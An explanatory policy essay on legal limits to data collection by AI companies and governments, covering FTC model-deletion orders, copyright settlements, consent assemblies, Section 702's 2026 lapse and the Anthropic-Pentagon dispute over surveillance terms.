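A company that has to delete data may still keep what a model learned from it. The FTC has therefore ordered some companies to destroy the models as well. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled its users, delete face recognition systems built with their photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built on data from children who had used its diet app without their parents' permission. In 2023 Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, had to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully.

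Such orders prevent a company from continuing to benefit from the data it collected after the collection stops. They also discourage other companies, which would lose the money they spent on training as well as the data. But by the end of 2025, the FTC had not used one against a leading general-purpose model.

There are several likely reasons. The FTC usually has to show that a company deceived people, treated them unfairly or broke a specific law such as the one on children's data, and the large chatbot developers describe their training in their terms, even if few people read them. The remedy is also hard to apply to a large model. If 0.1 per cent of the training text was unlawful, destroying the model would punish the company for the other 99.9 per cent, while deleting the text would leave the model unchanged. A regulator would have to be very confident and ready for years of litigation.

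A company that goes bankrupt may also try to sell the data it collected. Character.AI, which let people chat with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, some of them very intimate. American bankruptcy law makes it harder for a company to sell customers' data in violation of its own privacy policy, but the policy can allow a sale in advance.

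In early December a buyer bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to the court's approval. According to Character.AI's announcement, the service will continue and users' data will transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The attorneys general may have helped secure that exception, though the company already had strong reasons to be careful about children.

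### Copyright and disclosure

Copyright has cost AI developers more than privacy law has, because authors can sue for damages over each work. In June 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not build a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files but kept its models. Other judges have ruled differently on training. One held in 2025 that a company could not use Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a rival research tool. Another ruled for Meta but suggested that better evidence of harm to the market for books might have changed the result.

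The settlement was larger than the major AI companies' combined spending on content licences. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) cites an estimate that they had spent about 1 billion dollars, around 0.1 per cent of their expected spending on AI. The paper proposes that crawlers should need a site owner's agreement before copying anything for training. The European Union instead lets companies copy unless the owner objects in a machine-readable form, which leaves owners to do the work of objecting. An opt-in rule would raise the price of text, but it would help writers only where they own the rights, and it would not help the people they write about, such as someone whose illness a newspaper describes.

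Copyright and privacy law can work against each other. In *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (2026), the law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman argues that AI developers exploit the blurred boundary between the two. OpenAI has argued that neither law should stop it from copying its training data because the data was public, but it has also refused to disclose the data on the grounds that it is confidential. When the New York Times sued for copyright infringement and wanted OpenAI to keep users' chat logs as evidence, OpenAI objected that this would violate users' privacy. The objection had merit, since the case was forcing the company to keep chats that people had deleted. But OpenAI had shown less concern for the privacy of people whose details it copied from the web.

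Solow-Niederman describes two ways companies exploit the confusion. Some buy data from another business, such as a forum, under a contract that settles the copyright without anyone asking the people who wrote the posts. Others ask users for broad permission in the terms of service. Both methods favour established companies, because a start-up can't afford Reddit's archive and doesn't have a hundred million users to ask. Solow-Niederman therefore wants courts and regulators to borrow from the rules that decide which country's law applies to a dispute, so that a company can't switch between privacy and copyright as it suits.

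Disclosure would make this kind of switching easier to see. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. The law doesn't limit collection, but it could give regulators, journalists and customers something to object to. However, it requires only a high-level summary and sets no penalty of its own. A developer can write that its data includes "publicly available web pages", and readers still can't tell whether their own blogs are included. xAI, the company behind Grok, sued at the end of 2025, arguing that the law would make it reveal trade secrets.

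### Deciding together

Nearly all these rules leave decisions about data to individuals or to the company. Neither arrangement deals with data externalities, where one person's decision to share reveals something about someone else. Kyi and colleagues propose letting a randomly chosen group decide for everyone affected. They call this group a consent assembly and base it on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland has used for questions such as abortion.

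A regulator or a company would start by asking to use data for a particular purpose. The organisers would invite perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 people at random and choose an assembly of 30 to 200 volunteers who match the population in age, income and other characteristics. Members would hear from the company and from independent experts, then discuss the request in small groups. They could accept it, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a limit on how long the company keeps the data. A recommendation would need the support of at least 75 per cent of members to go forward.

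In one invented example, a start-up wants to buy photos that people uploaded to several websites years ago, to train an image generator. The websites can't ask everyone, because some users have closed their accounts and many photos show people who never had one. The assembly therefore includes people who never used the sites. It refuses the request because nobody who agreed to share photos with "third parties" could have expected this use. A different assembly might accept the same request for newer photos.

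The idea addresses the main weakness of individual consent, but Kyi and colleagues have only imagined these assemblies, so the refusal in their example is not evidence of what real people would decide. A majority could also agree to something that seriously harms a minority. The researchers suggest separate assemblies for groups at particular risk, which would require deciding who belongs to those groups. The GDPR normally treats consent as an individual choice, so unless lawmakers changed the rules, an assembly's decision might have to work as a default setting or as part of an approved code of conduct.

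Compliance would be simpler for companies, and they might get more data than they now do from people who reject every banner. That might appeal to websites that depend on consent for advertising. An AI developer that already trains on Europeans' public posts under legitimate interest, or on Americans' chats under its own terms, would gain much less, because an assembly could refuse it data that it can now use without asking.

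## Which limits have worked on governments?

A government can change the rules that limit its own data collection, as Britain did when Parliament created lighter rules for datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy. Limits are harder for an agency to escape when a court, a legislature or a supplier controls them. Such limits can reduce collection, leave it unchanged or lead the agency to collect data another way.

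### Warrants

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a judge's warrant to search. For decades, American courts held that it didn't protect records a person had given to a business, such as a bank or a phone company. The Supreme Court limited that rule in Carpenter v. United States (2018). It held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of records of the towers a suspect's phone had connected to, because those records could reveal so much.

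In June 2026 the Court went further in Chatrie v. United States. The police had used Google's location records to find phones near a bank robbery in Virginia. According to Just Security, the Court reasoned that even a short period of location history can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally, and so deserves the same protection.

Agencies argue that neither ruling covers purchases, because a broker sells its records voluntarily. The argument has some logic, since an advertising company or a foreign government could buy the same records. But the Court required a warrant because of what the records reveal, and they reveal the same things when an agency buys them.

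If the FBI wants to know who attended a protest, it needs a warrant to order a company to list the phones that were there. But if a broker sells location data covering the protest, the FBI can buy it without a warrant, subject only to whatever approval its own rules require.

Warrant requirements therefore limit agencies' power to demand data from companies, but agencies can still buy it. American military agencies were buying phone location data by 2020, two years after the Supreme Court's Carpenter ruling, although the timing alone doesn't prove that the ruling caused the purchases. Several branches of the military have also reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day, some of which include people's browsing history or the contents of their messages. Intelligence agencies seldom use such data as evidence at trial, so judges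 probably have few chances to decide whether buying it requires a warrant.

### Bans on buying data

Congress could close this gap by forbidding the purchases. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act with bipartisan support. It would have stopped federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Senate didn't take it up. Similar bills are still before Congress, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026.

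No ban on agencies buying data has taken effect, so they have kept buying it, and nobody knows how well a ban would work. A ban on buying any data that requires a warrant would expand whenever courts extended the warrant requirement, as they did in Chatrie. However, an agency that could no longer buy location records might use a language model to infer where people live and travel from data on their posts and purchases, which it might still be allowed to buy.

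For now, the intelligence agencies regulate their own purchases under a 2024 framework from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It provides extra protection for sensitive data but, as Just Security points out, doesn't specify that location records are sensitive. Each agency decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of information that identifies Americans, or more than a minimal amount about their habits over time. Each also chooses its own safeguards, such as restricting access or deleting Americans' details, so two agencies could buy the same file and protect it differently.

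*The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case* (Huddleston, 2026) supports closing the broker loophole but also calls for clearer limits on how the government uses data it already has. One model is a 2002 law that bars federal agencies from disclosing data they collect for statistics in a form that identifies someone without that person's consent. This purpose limitation rule has bound the government for more than twenty years. Congress would have to write a new one for bought data, because nobody gave that data to the government for a stated purpose.

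### Expiry dates

Congress often gives a surveillance law an expiry date so that the agencies have to justify it again. The legal authority for the NSA's phone records system lapsed in 2020, but the agency had already stopped using the system. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a better test of expiry dates because the agencies depend on it. It lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since Congress passed it in 2008.

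Section 702 lets the government order American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), ODNI estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target exchanges messages with an American, the government collects the American's messages too. The FBI can then search the collection for that American without a warrant.

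Section 702's lapse in June did not stop collection, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme for up to a year at a time. The court reviews the government's procedures for choosing targets and handling their data, and it reportedly gave its latest approval in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that an order in force when the law expires remains valid until the order's own end date. Companies must still comply, and the law still protects them from liability for doing so. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, calculates that the approval runs until 17 March 2027, which gives the agencies nine months of collection after the lapse.

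After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly obtain 350,000 such orders, so collection under this law would fall sharply. Some of it might continue under another authority. Six days before the lapse, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to find other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order, which needs no vote in Congress.

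In November the heads of the CIA, the Justice Department and ODNI asked Congress to restore Section 702. Some supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants Congress to act before its new members take office in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes him as predicting "a very different 702" if Congress waits. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, another Democrat, is also pressing for renewal. More than 25 civil society groups oppose adding it to the defence bill without a proper debate. As of the last report, on 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to include it.

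The main dispute is over searches for Americans. In the government's view, these searches resemble purchases because both let an agency read, without a warrant, material it would need a warrant to demand.

| Information about an American | A warrant is necessary | No warrant is necessary, on the government's view |
|---|---|---|
| Where their phone has been | To order a phone company to hand over the records | To buy the records from a broker |
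| What their emails say | To order the email provider to hand them over | To search emails already collected under Section 702 |

*Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it lawfully holds. For example, an FBI agent investigating tax fraud can get the suspect's tax returns from the tax authority without one. The comparison is imperfect because people who email a friend abroad, unlike taxpayers, are not sending their information to the government. In 2025 a federal district court instead compared the searches to looking through a phone that the police have lawfully seized, which requires a warrant under Riley v. California, but the special court sides with the government.

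The government says that more than 60 per cent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. This is a good argument for keeping the programme, but a weaker one for searching its data for information about Americans without a warrant. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found in 2023 that the agencies had not shown those searches to be nearly as valuable as the programme overall. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would require a warrant for them, except in emergencies.

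The FBI's own count of these searches fell by 94 per cent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI's internal approval procedures, which Congress wrote into law in 2024, probably explain much of the fall. But the searches rose by about a third between 2024 and 2025, an increase ODNI called slight. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the true number may be much higher, because the FBI has not tracked all its searches. The approval procedures limited how often the FBI looked for Americans' messages, but not how many messages the government collected.

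An expiry date also gives supporters of surveillance a chance to expand the law. According to House Intelligence Committee Democrats, the 2024 renewal contained more than 50 reforms to protect Americans and improve the FBI's compliance. Goitein points out that the renewal also let the government compel help from a much wider range of companies.

### A judge's approval in advance

The American court approves a year of collection under Section 702 without ruling on each target. Britain's ordinary rules are stricter, because a judge has to approve the warrant for each bulk dataset or type of dataset. American agencies can buy similar data without a judge's approval.

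Approval in advance forces an agency to write down its reasons and persuade someone who doesn't work for it. It is hard to tell how much collection this prevents. British judges refused one of 90 applications for class warrants in 2024. The judges may be too lenient, or the agencies may not submit weak applications because they expect a refusal. The number of warrants for bulk datasets was roughly the same in 2023 as in 2019, so judicial approval has not visibly reduced collection, though there might have been more without it.

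A judge also knows only what the agency puts in the application, and doesn't examine each dataset the agency later adds under a class warrant. Under Part 7A, the judge doesn't consider whether the agency needs the data.

Advances in AI make this weakness more serious, because a judge approves a dataset based on what the agency expects to do with it. Suppose that in January a judge approves a warrant for a collection of travel bookings, which analysts will search by name. In March the agency gets a model that can guess from the same bookings who is having an affair or attending religious gatherings. Unless the warrant limits the methods of analysis, the judge may not consider the new use until the agency applies to renew it, up to twelve months after the first approval. Inspectors may discover the new use sooner, but only after the analysts have started using the model.

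### A supplier's terms

An agency that relies on a company's AI model may have to accept the company's conditions. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to 200 million dollars. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed agencies to analyse foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and AI weapons that kill without human oversight.

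That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways existing law did not foresee. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms.

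Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Congress had created that label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August, a district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to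 stop it performing national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued in November that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

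Neither lawsuit will decide what surveillance the law should allow. The California judge wrote in an earlier order that this question was not for the court to answer in that case.

The Pentagon turned to other suppliers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to use their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. However, in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official conceded that Claude's rivals were "just behind" for specialised government work. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have slowed some analysis, but it did not stop the Pentagon from buying data.

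The Pentagon says it needs no further restriction because the law and its own policies already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in using AI for such surveillance, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon also objects to letting a company's executives veto the military decisions of an elected government.

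Both sides may be sincere, because they seem to define surveillance differently. The Pentagon does not count its purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance, whereas Amodei has cited such purchases as an example of what the law still permits. Wittes (2026) points out in *The Situation* that "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law. A ban on unlawful surveillance would add nothing to the Pentagon's own wording, so Anthropic must have wanted to exclude some legal surveillance.

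Wittes supports Anthropic's lawsuit but suggests narrowing the company's rule to the covert gathering of bulk data on Americans, leaving the government free to analyse data it has lawfully acquired. The narrower rule would be clearer, but it would also permit much of what worries Amodei, since an agency could buy records of millions of people's movements and use Claude to find the protesters among them.

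Even a clear contract term is a poor substitute for a law, because it binds only one company's customers and the company may not know when they break it. The California court found that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon types into Claude or enforce its terms by technical means. The Pentagon's lawyers might still have respected the term, which would explain why the Pentagon fought so hard to remove it. But the people whose data the Pentagon analyses are not parties to the contract and would probably never learn of a breach. Huddleston argues that Congress, not officials or judges, should settle these questions.

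Companies have more control when they design a product so that they never hold the data. When the messaging service Signal received a grand jury subpoena in October 2026, it could provide only the dates an account was created and last connected. The government can't make Signal hand over messages that Signal doesn't have, whereas it can replace a supplier of AI models.

The Pentagon's argument that existing policy is enough depends partly on rules that the White House is rewriting. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster. According to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), it directs the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading AI companies. It also replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum and the accompanying framework for AI in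 national security. Just Security considers the Biden rules an important step, though they left agencies a lot of discretion and relied almost entirely on internal oversight.

The new memorandum requires agencies to use AI consistently with civil liberties and privacy law, but doesn't explain how. A more detailed framework was due in September 2026. The government does not appear to have published it by early December, so it is unclear whether it will restrict agencies' use of AI on data they have bought.
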